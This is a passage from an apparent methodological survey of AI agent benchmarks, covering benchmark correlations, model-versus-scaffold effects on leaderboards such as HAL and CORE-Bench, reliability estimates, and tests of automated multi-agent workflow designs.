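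The evidence for the "fall" in the title is weaker. On four of these benchmarks, excluding GPQA Diamond, the first component's share was 92% for models from early 2023 to early 2024, 80% for the following months and 64% from September 2024. Krakauer suggests that the share fell because reasoning models had begun to specialize. But the last group contains only four models, and four models with random scores on four benchmarks would typically have a first component of around 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small for a firm conclusion. Saturation could also explain part of the fall, because by then the differences between the best models' GSM8K scores were mostly noise.

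After subtracting the first component, Krakauer found that MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated positively (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), while correlations across the two groups were mostly negative. Krakauer interprets this as a tradeoff between reasoning and routine execution that the general factor hides.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. If five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, subtracting it forces the remaining correlations to average about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Only the grouping is informative, and it may reflect difficulty instead of distinct abilities. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easiest benchmarks, and MATH and GPQA Diamond were much harder for the models of the time. Weak models improve first on easy tests, while strong models improve on hard ones, which can split benchmarks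 by difficulty even if they measure the same ability.

Researchers outside Epoch have also fitted a version of its index with four abilities per model instead of one. They included human test-takers, which makes a single scale hard to defend. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the reverse, and no single ranking can produce both results. In the four-ability version, a benchmark's expected score depends on a weighted sum

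a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d

where each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each a is the weight that the benchmark gives it and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The same S-shaped curve as in the ECI turns this sum into a score.

The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. FrontierMath falls mainly under scientific knowledge and reasoning, as does GPQA, while SWE-Bench Pro falls mainly under agentic work. Epoch's second component and Zhu's three factors suggest roughly the same division. The version with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did.

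Its weakness is sparse data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated fits produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve. Four numbers probably describe a model's abilities more accurately than one, but the data don't yet determine which four abilities those numbers should represent.

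### Why correlation does not show transfer

Even perfect data on thousands of models would not show that improving one skill improves another. Consider an invented developer with three yearly releases:

| Release | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40% | 30% |
| 2025 | 60% | 50% |
| 2026 | 80% | 70% |

The correlation is exactly 1. The developer may have improved a general ability each year, or it may have had separate teams working on mathematics and programming, with neither team's work affecting the other domain. If it cuts the programming team in 2027 and keeps the mathematics team, programming scores might rise to 80% along with mathematics scores in the first case, but would stay at 70% in the second. The earlier scores are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which will happen.

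Adding more companies doesn't solve this if they all work on both subjects. Adjusting for a model's release date or size doesn't either, because among models of the same age and size, the better-funded developers may still have done more work on everything.

A low correlation is equally poor evidence that skills don't transfer. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, the correlation was −0.635, and adjusting for model size barely changed it. The two benchmarks thus seem to reflect one ability in the first sample and a tradeoff in the second. Neither correlation shows how more mathematics training would affect a particular model's MuSR score.

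The choice of models also affects how well an average reflects each benchmark in it. If two rescaled benchmarks correlate at r, their average correlates with each of them at √[(1 + r)/2]. At r = 0.5 this is 0.87, so the average is a good guide to both. At r = −0.635 it is 0.43, and a buyer who chose among those 188 models by their average could easily choose one that is poor at the task they need it for.

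Correlations are still useful for prediction. If a new model was developed in a similar way to the others, its scores on eleven benchmarks will give a good estimate of its score on the twelfth. The estimate is least reliable for a model whose developer worked on only one domain, because few such models are in the data. Training experiments create such models deliberately, so these experiments can directly test whether gains in one domain transfer to others.

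## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Many of the scores behind these correlations come from agents, which can improve through changes to the model or the scaffold. If a new scaffold raises the score while the model stays the same, the gain is not evidence that the model improved, and it may not appear on a benchmark where the model runs in a different scaffold. Researchers can measure such gains by running the same models in several scaffolds on the same tasks.

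### Nine models on nine benchmarks

A group at Princeton University built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks separately. Its first large study, in 2025, included 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The benchmarks include GAIA, AssistantBench, SciCode, ScienceAgentBench, CORE-Bench and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, as well as tests of competitive programming, customer service and the use of live websites. Before then, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

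Most of the scaffolds were specialized. CORE-Agent, for example, has prompts for reproducing the results of published papers. The group also built a generalist scaffold, with the same prompts and tools for every benchmark, and ran the same models in both. The specialized scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on the SWE-bench tasks, although it usually cost more. These scores therefore partly reflect advice that people wrote into the scaffold, and CORE-Agent's advice about papers would not help the same model with an unrelated task, such as rebooking a flight.

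Some scaffolds also suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, the benchmark of live websites, Claude models scored higher in the scaffold BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models scored higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Testing both companies' models in only one of these scaffolds would have favored one company. Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, though their accuracies were only two points apart.

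HAL's best-known finding is that raising reasoning effort from low or none to high gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons across four models. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in most cases, but the 21 include ties. Even if all 21 were decreases, a count at least that high would occur by chance about one time in five if increases and decreases were equally likely. The "high" setting also allowed the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little for a long task. The result is weak evidence that reasoning hurts agents, but it does show that extra reasoning did not reliably improve them.

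### One model, 42% or 95%

In November 2025, HAL listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.2% on the 45 tasks in CORE-Bench's hardest level. The older Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 51.1%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and it scored 77.8%. The HAL team confirmed the result and declared the benchmark solved on December 3 (Kapoor, 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

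Carlini had also found grading errors. The benchmark's developers had run each task three times to set the range of accepted answers. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and removed a ninth, which depended on a dataset that was no longer online. This raised the score from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44, or 95.5% (one of the nine must already have counted as a pass).

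The new scaffold therefore added 16 solved tasks and the regrading added 7. Princeton's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a regraded score only for this agent, so 77.8%, its score before regrading, is fairer to compare with other agents' scores. The new scaffold also roughly halved the cost, from $169 to $87. The same model scored 33.3% in HAL's generalist scaffold, according to Princeton's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

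Claude Code did not help every model so much:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |

The model that leads in CORE-Agent comes last in Claude Code. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code added about 14 points on average, but Opus 4.5 gained about 36 and Opus 4.1 lost about 9. Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction between model and scaffold. It matters more than the average for comparing models, because a scaffold that added 14 points to every model would leave their order unchanged. Each score comes from a single pass through the 45 tasks, so chance could explain Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks, but not Opus 4.5's gain of 16.

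Kapoor suggests two explanations. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. Nobody has tested either. If the first explanation is right, scores on a leaderboard with one standard scaffold will increasingly depend on how closely that scaffold resembles the one each developer trained for.

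### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The CORE-Bench comparison came about by accident, but Starace planned one and registered the hypotheses before collecting any data. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of GAIA's public questions, and each agent attempted every question three times.

- ReAct is a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the same model three roles. It plans, carries out the plan, and then judges the answer and can ask for another attempt.
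- The planner-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools, then passes that plan to a fresh prompt that can use them.

On the 86 Level 2 questions, leaving out runs that a software defect had interrupted, the scores were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
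| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

A different model scores highest on each scaffold, though Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always last. The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models fit this prediction on the easier Level 1 questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model is no less sensitive to the scaffold than the weakest.

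Three flaws weaken these results. One is a defect that affected only Claude models, mostly on the two planning scaffolds, where it interrupted 17% and 21% of Opus's Level 2 runs. If those runs count as failures, the 28-point gap falls to 14. The 28-point figure is right only if the interrupted runs would have succeeded about as often as the others.

ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so comparisons with it mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and the gap between them is 1 point for Opus, 3 or 4 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. Haiku's gap is also by far the largest on Level 1. The evidence that strong models are as sensitive to the scaffold as weak ones therefore depends on comparisons in which the tools differed. One weak model doing badly in one scaffold is not enough to show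 that weak models are more sensitive, but the question is more open than the main result suggests.

Starace switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, contrary to the registered plan. This keeps the comparison fair but makes it less realistic. A scaffold that makes the model write a plan may help most when the model would otherwise start acting immediately, so its advantage could shrink with reasoning on.

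With equal tools, the better scaffold still depends on the model. Planner-actor-rater is clearly better for Haiku, and planner-executor is clearly better for Gemini, so choosing either one as the standard would favor one of these models.

### When the scaffold does the work

A scaffold can also make different models look the same. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) reexamined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. ComtradeBench tests whether an agent can collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean table. In the original version, the scaffold did all of this and the model only filled in a few details. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

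The grader was also faulty, because it checked the table's form but did not compare its contents with the true records. When Zhang and colleagues changed the scaffold so that the models did the work, and graded the table's contents, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two small open models. Both changes were needed to tell the models apart. With the original scaffold, every model submitted the same table, so even a perfect grader would have given them all the same score.

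This is an extreme case, but the group also tested TAU-bench, an established customer-service benchmark. Switching among its four built-in scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the ranking of models.

### Ranking models and ranking agents

These experiments show that rankings can change, but not how far to trust an ordinary leaderboard. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated this from 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They used generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by source. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

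reliability = V_m / [V_m + V_mt/n_t + V_ms/n_s + V_r/(n_t × n_s)]

V_m is the variance between models in their average level over all tasks and scaffolds of this kind. V_mt is the model-by-task variance, which is large when different models are good at different tasks. V_ms is the model-by-scaffold variance, the interaction described above. V_r is the residual variance, including luck. n_t and n_s are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means that the observed order of the models would stay the same with new tasks and scaffolds, and 0 means that the order is all noise.

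Suppose that V_m is 1, V_mt is 2, V_ms is 1.5 and V_r is 3.29, the standard residual when each result is a pass or a fail. With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds,

1 / (1 + 2/50 + 1.5/2 + 3.29/100) = 1 / 1.823 = 0.55

Almost all of the noise comes from the scaffold term, 0.75. An infinite number of tasks would remove the task and residual terms and leave that one untouched:

1 / (1 + 0.75) = 0.57

Running 25 tasks in each of 4 scaffolds would be a better use of the same 100 runs per model. The reliability would then be 1 / (1 + 0.08 + 0.375 + 0.033) = 0.67, even with half as many tasks.

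If the aim is instead to rank agents, the benchmark should also detect differences between scaffolds. Suppose the variance between scaffolds is 0.5 and the task-by-scaffold variance is 1. The signal is now 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3, the noise is (2 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.126, and the reliability is 3/3.126 = 0.96. A benchmark can therefore be excellent for ranking agents but only mediocre for ranking the models inside them.

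Hardy and colleagues found this pattern on all nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for models | The same with unlimited tasks | Reliability for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| TAU-bench (airline) | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
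| SWE-bench Verified (part) | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 307 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

Reliability is between 0.935 and 0.994 for agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. An unlimited number of tasks would raise each of these figures by less than 0.10. If the estimates are right, GAIA scores from one or two scaffolds are very weak evidence of which model is better, although GAIA is the usual test of general assistance in the mixed set.

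The estimates for models are rough, however, because two or three scaffolds per benchmark are too few to measure the interaction between model and scaffold well. On Online Mind2Web, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The USACO data cover 13 models in 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. The TAU-bench data include a scaffold that HAL's developers had discarded because its prompt contained test examples. Whatever these estimates are, it follows from the formula that adding tasks cannot remove noise from the choice of scaffold.

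### One benchmark or nine

Hardy and colleagues also analyzed the nine benchmarks together, which bears directly on whether a gain in one domain is evidence of a gain in others. In this analysis, a model's level on a benchmark is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that benchmark. The estimated standard deviations, squared, give these variances:

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
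| Model, in general | 0.61 |
| Model by benchmark | 0.27 |
| Model by scaffold | 0.13 |
| Model by scaffold, differing between benchmarks | 0.30 |

The general part has about twice the variance of the benchmark-specific part. Two benchmarks would therefore correlate at 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27) = 0.69 if researchers could average over many tasks and scaffolds. This is close to the median correlation of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories, using different data and methods. Neither result shows why the benchmarks correlate.

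In practice, a benchmark score contains the other terms as well. With one scaffold and so many tasks that task noise hardly matters, a single benchmark ranks models' general level with a reliability of

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

Spreading the same tasks over nine benchmarks divides the second and fourth terms by nine:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03) = 0.76

The full projections, which include task noise, are about 0.44 and 0.75. Breadth helps this much because an advantage on one benchmark, or in one scaffold on one benchmark, tends to average out. Breadth can also save money. Running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of about 0.71, while the full set cost more than $47,000.

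This supports averaging across domains to rank models overall. It gives less support to treating a single benchmark as a sign of general progress, because by this estimate more than half of the differences between models on one benchmark are noise for that purpose. The method also counts a special strength in one domain, such as data analysis, as noise.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of models' general levels against four outside benchmarks. On all four, their ranking matched the benchmark's ranking more closely than a plain average of HAL scores did. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.79 for their ranking and 0.46 for the HAL average. Each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive by itself.

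### A larger share for the model

A study from November 2026 seems to contradict these results. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analyzed 166 public runs of the whole SWE-bench Verified benchmark, each made by one agent on all 500 tasks. The study uses item response theory, the same family of methods as Epoch AI's capability index, and divides an agent's ability into three parts:

ability = model + scaffold + pair

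The pair term is whatever remains after accounting for the typical effects of the model and the scaffold. It includes real interaction between the two, but also luck and unlabeled differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

| Data | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, well-connected subset | 81% | 14% | 5% |
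| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If a company submits one model in one private scaffold, the data can't separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. Bulut therefore kept only models that appeared in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that appeared with at least two models. This left 35 runs with ten models and ten scaffolds, so the 81% is imprecise, with an interval from 54% to 93%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has far more overlap between models and scaffolds, and its interval is 82% to 93%.

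In these data, most models keep their rank when the scaffold changes. Bulut estimated models' abilities on Terminal-Bench using only runs in scaffolds other than Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. The estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same models' results in Terminus 2. The sum of the model and scaffold effects predicted the score of a left-out run with an average error of 4.1 points. The average of the same model's other runs predicted it almost as well, with an error of 4.9 points.

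There were exceptions. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with the software company EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds. The pair term was small but statistically necessary on both benchmarks.

### How the results fit together

The two studies differ greatly in the ratio of model-by-scaffold variance to variance between models. The reliability limit that Hardy and colleagues report for their SWE-bench tasks implies a ratio of about 1.6. In Bulut's well-connected subset, the ratio is 0.31 / 5.11 = 0.06. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability for ranking models in that subset would be 5.11 / (5.11 + 0.31) = 0.94.

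Much of the gap probably comes from which models each study compares. The SWE-bench submissions run from October 2023 to September 2026 and solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the tasks. Over that range, a better scaffold rarely makes an old model overtake a new one. If the models' abilities varied only as much as the pair term does, the same calculation would give 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.31) = 0.50. A ranking can therefore become unreliable just because the models are closer in ability, even if the scaffold's absolute effect stays the same.

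This also explains how CORE-Bench can have the highest reliability for models in HAL even though switching to Claude Code turned the best of four Claude models into the worst. HAL tested 34 models on CORE-Bench, and agents' scores range from about 4% to 78%, so most pairs of models are far apart. The four Claude models were much closer. Similarly, in Starace's test on GAIA, the three strongest models changed order while the two weakest kept their ranks.

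The results also depend on which scaffolds are compared. HAL usually pairs a specialized scaffold with a generalist one, which can reveal interactions between model and scaffold. The teams behind the SWE-bench submissions chose their own combinations and probably submitted few bad ones, so their leaderboard would understate how much a careless choice can lower a score. HAL's SWE-bench data include only 26 combinations for 24 models, so few models were run in more than one scaffold, and HAL's estimate for that benchmark deserves less weight than the Terminal-Bench result.

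Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) fits this explanation. According to Starace's summary, the study covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and tested whether results on some of the tasks could predict results on all of them. When the scaffolds changed, predictions of the exact scores got worse but predictions of the ranking stayed accurate. This should happen if a new scaffold shifts most scores in the same direction and the models' scores differ widely. For example, if three models solve 30%, 50% and 70% of the tasks and a new scaffold adds 5, 15 and 10 percentage points, every score changes but the order stays the same. If the models started at 60%, 62% and 64%, the same additions would put the second model ahead of the third.

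A 30-point difference between models on an agent benchmark is thus good evidence about the models even if their scaffolds differ, but a 3-point difference is at most evidence about the two agents, each a model combined with its scaffold. Gains from one year's models to the next are often large enough to be evidence about the models, while the lead of one company's newest model over another's is usually too small.

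### The same model on six benchmarks

Most of these comparisons change the scaffold on one benchmark at a time. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* instead puts general-purpose scaffolds through six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and tests of customer service, technical support, personal assistance and research. All of them run through one shared format, and nobody tunes the scaffolds for a particular benchmark. It covers five scaffolds and five models. These were its top five agents at launch:

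| Scaffold | Model | Average success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 |
| ReAct with tool shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 |

The four results for Claude Opus 4.5 span 11 points, while CORE-Agent and Claude Code differ by 36 points on CORE-Bench. Averages naturally have a smaller range, since a scaffold that suits one benchmark may not suit another. The table also leaves out any weaker combinations, so the full range could be wider. The choice of model still explained most of the differences between agents. For instance, the two open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 18 to 29 points on average.

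Claude Opus 4.5 did better in a scaffold built with OpenAI's software than in Claude Code. If Anthropic trained the model for Claude Code, the advantage does not seem to extend to every task. General scaffolds also seem to have improved since HAL's first study. In several cases they matched systems built for a single benchmark, whereas HAL's generalist scaffold usually scored below the specialized ones. That comparison is approximate, because the specialized systems' scores came from other leaderboards and used other models.

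One component, tool shortlisting, raised the performance of every model tested. It narrows a long list of available tools to those relevant to the task. The leaderboard's headline scores are averages, so they don't show whether shortlisting helped on all six benchmarks. The benefit is probably greatest where an agent has many tools to choose from. An agent that answers GPQA or AIME questions without tools has nothing to shortlist, so shortlisting could raise its average across the six benchmarks without changing its mathematics or science scores.

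## Tests of agent designs in several domains

A change to the scaffold can raise an agent's scores in one domain and lower them in another. In many papers on agent design that report gains in mathematics, programming and question answering, the researchers designed a separate agent for each benchmark. No single agent achieved all the gains, so these results don't rule out such a trade-off.

### How a workflow search works

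Many automatic design methods borrow their procedure from *AFlow*. It treats a workflow as a Python program that calls a fixed model, and looks for the program that scores best on one benchmark. The program can use ready-made operations, such as revising an answer, combining several answers or running tests on code. The search goes like this:

1. AFlow sets aside a random 20% of the benchmark for validation and keeps the rest for the final test. It runs a blank workflow on the validation questions five times and keeps the questions whose scores vary most.
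2. It picks one of the best workflows so far, or the blank one.
3. A language model reads that workflow, its mistakes and the record of earlier changes to it, then rewrites a prompt or part of the code.
4. AFlow runs the new workflow on the validation questions several times and records its score and whether the change helped.
5. After a set number of rounds, often 20, AFlow returns the workflow with the highest score.

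With n candidates in step 2, the chance of picking workflow i is

P(i) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × e^(0.4(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ e^(0.4(sⱼ − s_max))

where s is a workflow's score and s_max is the highest score. If three candidates score 60, 58 and 50 out of 100, their chances are 61%, 31% and 8%. Without the first term, the weakest would have a chance of about 1%, and the search could get stuck refining an early success.

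*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a 20-round search that cost about $44 and produced one program for one kind of task. The program drafts an answer, refines it and checks it for essential tools.

AFlow beat hand-designed methods by 5.7% on average over six benchmarks. This is good evidence that, given example tasks and a grader from a new domain, the method will probably find a useful workflow there. But AFlow produced a separate workflow for each benchmark, so the results don't show whether the one for MATH would help with HumanEval. Other papers that use one method to make a different agent for each benchmark also don't show how any of those agents would do outside its own benchmark.

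The searches also use few examples. A fifth of HumanEval is 33 problems, so each problem changes the score by three percentage points, and the top score among 20 workflows may be due to luck. Testing on the remaining problems prevents this luck from inflating the reported score, but the search may still have picked the wrong workflow.

### One model in every role

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes OneFlow, a similar search that also penalizes cost, and examines whether such workflows need several agents. In most of them, agents such as a programmer and a reviewer are the same model with different instructions. That model can play every role in a single conversation if it receives each role's instructions in turn. If it receives the same text at each step as the separate agents would, its answers should follow the same distribution as theirs.

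These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | DROP | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 89.1 | 72.6 | 87.0 | 51.3 | 71.1 | 66.2 | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 50.9 | 71.2 | 78.9 | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 90.1 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 55.6 | 72.1 | 83.1 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one agent | 91.1 | 78.8 | 92.9 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 81.1 | $4.09 |
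| OneFlow, separate agents | 91.6 | 81.1 | 93.0 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 92.1 | 81.4 | 93.3 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 81.7 | $1.71 |

With OneFlow's workflows, one agent came within a point of separate agents on every benchmark. With AFlow's workflows, the results were less close, and one agent scored 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA. When one agent plays every role in a single conversation, the model sees everything written in earlier roles, which may sometimes distract it. The one-agent costs are estimates that assume the model never reprocesses text it has already read.

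OneFlow scored higher than direct answering on all six benchmarks, but it ran a new search for each one. Its gain on HumanEval was small, from 89.1% to 92.1%, or about four problems. On DROP, asking the model to reason step by step alone gives 12.7 of the 15.5 points gained.

Even a simple agent design can raise scores on one mathematics benchmark and lower them on another. In the OneFlow study, asking the model several times and taking the most common answer raised the GSM8K score from 87.1% to 92.6% but lowered the MATH score from 50.9% to 37.7%. Sun and colleagues got a small gain on MATH with the same method and model, so the loss may come from how the OneFlow study compared answers.

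### The same designs on ten benchmarks

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, come closer to testing one design across domains. They ran a single agent and six published multi-agent designs on ten benchmarks, with the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and graders. Each design attempted 3,302 tasks three times. The researchers also ran each design once on GAIA's 165 public questions. The table shows five of the ten benchmarks, including BBH (the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles) and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions:

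| Design | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | BBH | IFEval | All ten | Tokens per task (all ten) | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.9% | 85.0% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 63.1% | 76.7% | 23,713 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 36.7% | 81.2% | 72.2% | 94.6% | 65.6% | 79.7% | 30,037 | 36.4% |
| LLM-Debate | 27.8% | 94.7% | 72.9% | 70.3% | 53.2% | 74.7% | 32,987 | 37.0% |
| CAMEL | 26.7% | 88.0% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 68.6% | 7,725 | 39.4% |
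| AutoGen | 17.8% | 61.1% | 73.8% | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 11,635 | 35.8% |
| Jarvis | 25.6% | 88.8% | 75.1% | 53.0% | 43.0% | 69.3% | 8,654 | 46.7% |
| ChatEval | 4.4% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 85.3% | 74.9% | 103,023 | 38.2% |

Only EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts over successive generations, beat the single agent overall. Its lead was 3 points, but this falls to 1.2 when BBH is excluded. It did worse than the single agent on all three mathematics benchmarks.

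All six multi-agent designs raised the MBPP score and lowered the AIME score. The designs rank in nearly opposite order on the two benchmarks (rank correlation −0.83), and ChatEval has both the largest gain on MBPP and the largest loss on AIME. This pair of benchmarks was picked from 45 because it stands out, and AIME has only 30 problems. But a pattern like this would be very unlikely if designs that helped with short programs generally helped with competition mathematics.

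Using more tokens did not reliably help either. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent but scored lower overall, partly because discussion can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues checked 371 GSM8K problems where the first agent's answer was easy to extract. The final answer had changed from right to wrong in 36 cases and from wrong to right in only 6.

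On GAIA, the best design was Jarvis, in which a controller plans the task and delegates the parts. It beat the single agent by 15 questions, although it scored 7 points lower over the ten benchmarks. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, Jarvis scored lower than the single agent (26.1% to 30.9%). The better design therefore depended on the model, as in the earlier scaffold comparisons on GAIA.

GPT-4.1 scored 66.7% on the same questions in a workflow based on Claude Code, but with a different runtime and different limits. Oddly, it did better on the hardest level (69.2%) than on the easiest (60.4%). Because the questions are public, this may mean that some answers came from memory or from published copies.

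### Whether the tasks need several agents

These comparisons may be unfair to multi-agent designs. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that single-question tests cannot show the value of coordination, because a competent agent can answer them in one pass. They surveyed 20 methods for generating workflows and counted 121 uses of a dataset, 85 of which involved single mathematics questions, short factual questions or short functions. If they are right, OneFlow's single agent may match several agents mainly because the tasks did not require more than one.

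To test this, Guo and colleagues made existing tasks harder without writing new questions. One method bundles several questions about the same document. Another bundles questions that each come with their own document, so that the agent has to match them up. A third hides the relevant document among decoys. They then gave a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the same computing budget as a single agent and as a workflow:

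| Task | Workflow | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about long documents, original | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Questions about financial filings, original | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| Questions about long documents, hardened | 51.6% | 12.3% |

The reversal is large, but Guo and colleagues treat it only as proof that such a reversal can happen. The workflow also scored higher on the hardened tasks than on the originals, which suggests that the two sets differ in more than difficulty.

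The main experiments covered 44 sets of hardened tasks from 12 datasets. With a small model, untrained workflows averaged 32.1%, compared with 20.7% for single agents with tools. With a larger model, the averages were 47.5% and 30.8%.

However, all these tasks came from the same three methods. A bundle of separate questions is easy to divide among agents, and several long documents soon fill a small model's context window. The results support using workflows when the material exceeds what one agent can handle at once. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as repairing a program, where the parts depend on one another. Fu and colleagues' results on GAIA, which does require many steps, show an advantage for one design with one model, but no general advantage for multi-agent designs.

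### Moving a workflow to another domain

The direct test is to find a workflow in one domain and run it unchanged in another. So, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, did this with six domains and the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B. They gave AFlow at most 100 examples from each domain. Each row below is a workflow, each column is a test, and bold marks the domain where AFlow found the workflow:

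| Found in | Law | Detective puzzles | Multi-document questions | Science | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | **61.7** | 41.2 | 47.6 | 40.8 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Detective puzzles | 63.3 | **40.8** | 49.6 | 38.9 | 62.3 | 55.2 |
| Multi-document questions | 51.7 | 41.4 | **48.1** | 39.3 | 62.0 | 48.9 |
| Science | 56.0 | 39.2 | 47.6 | **33.0** | 57.2 | 71.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.5 | 37.8 | 46.8 | 35.9 | **59.8** | 58.1 |
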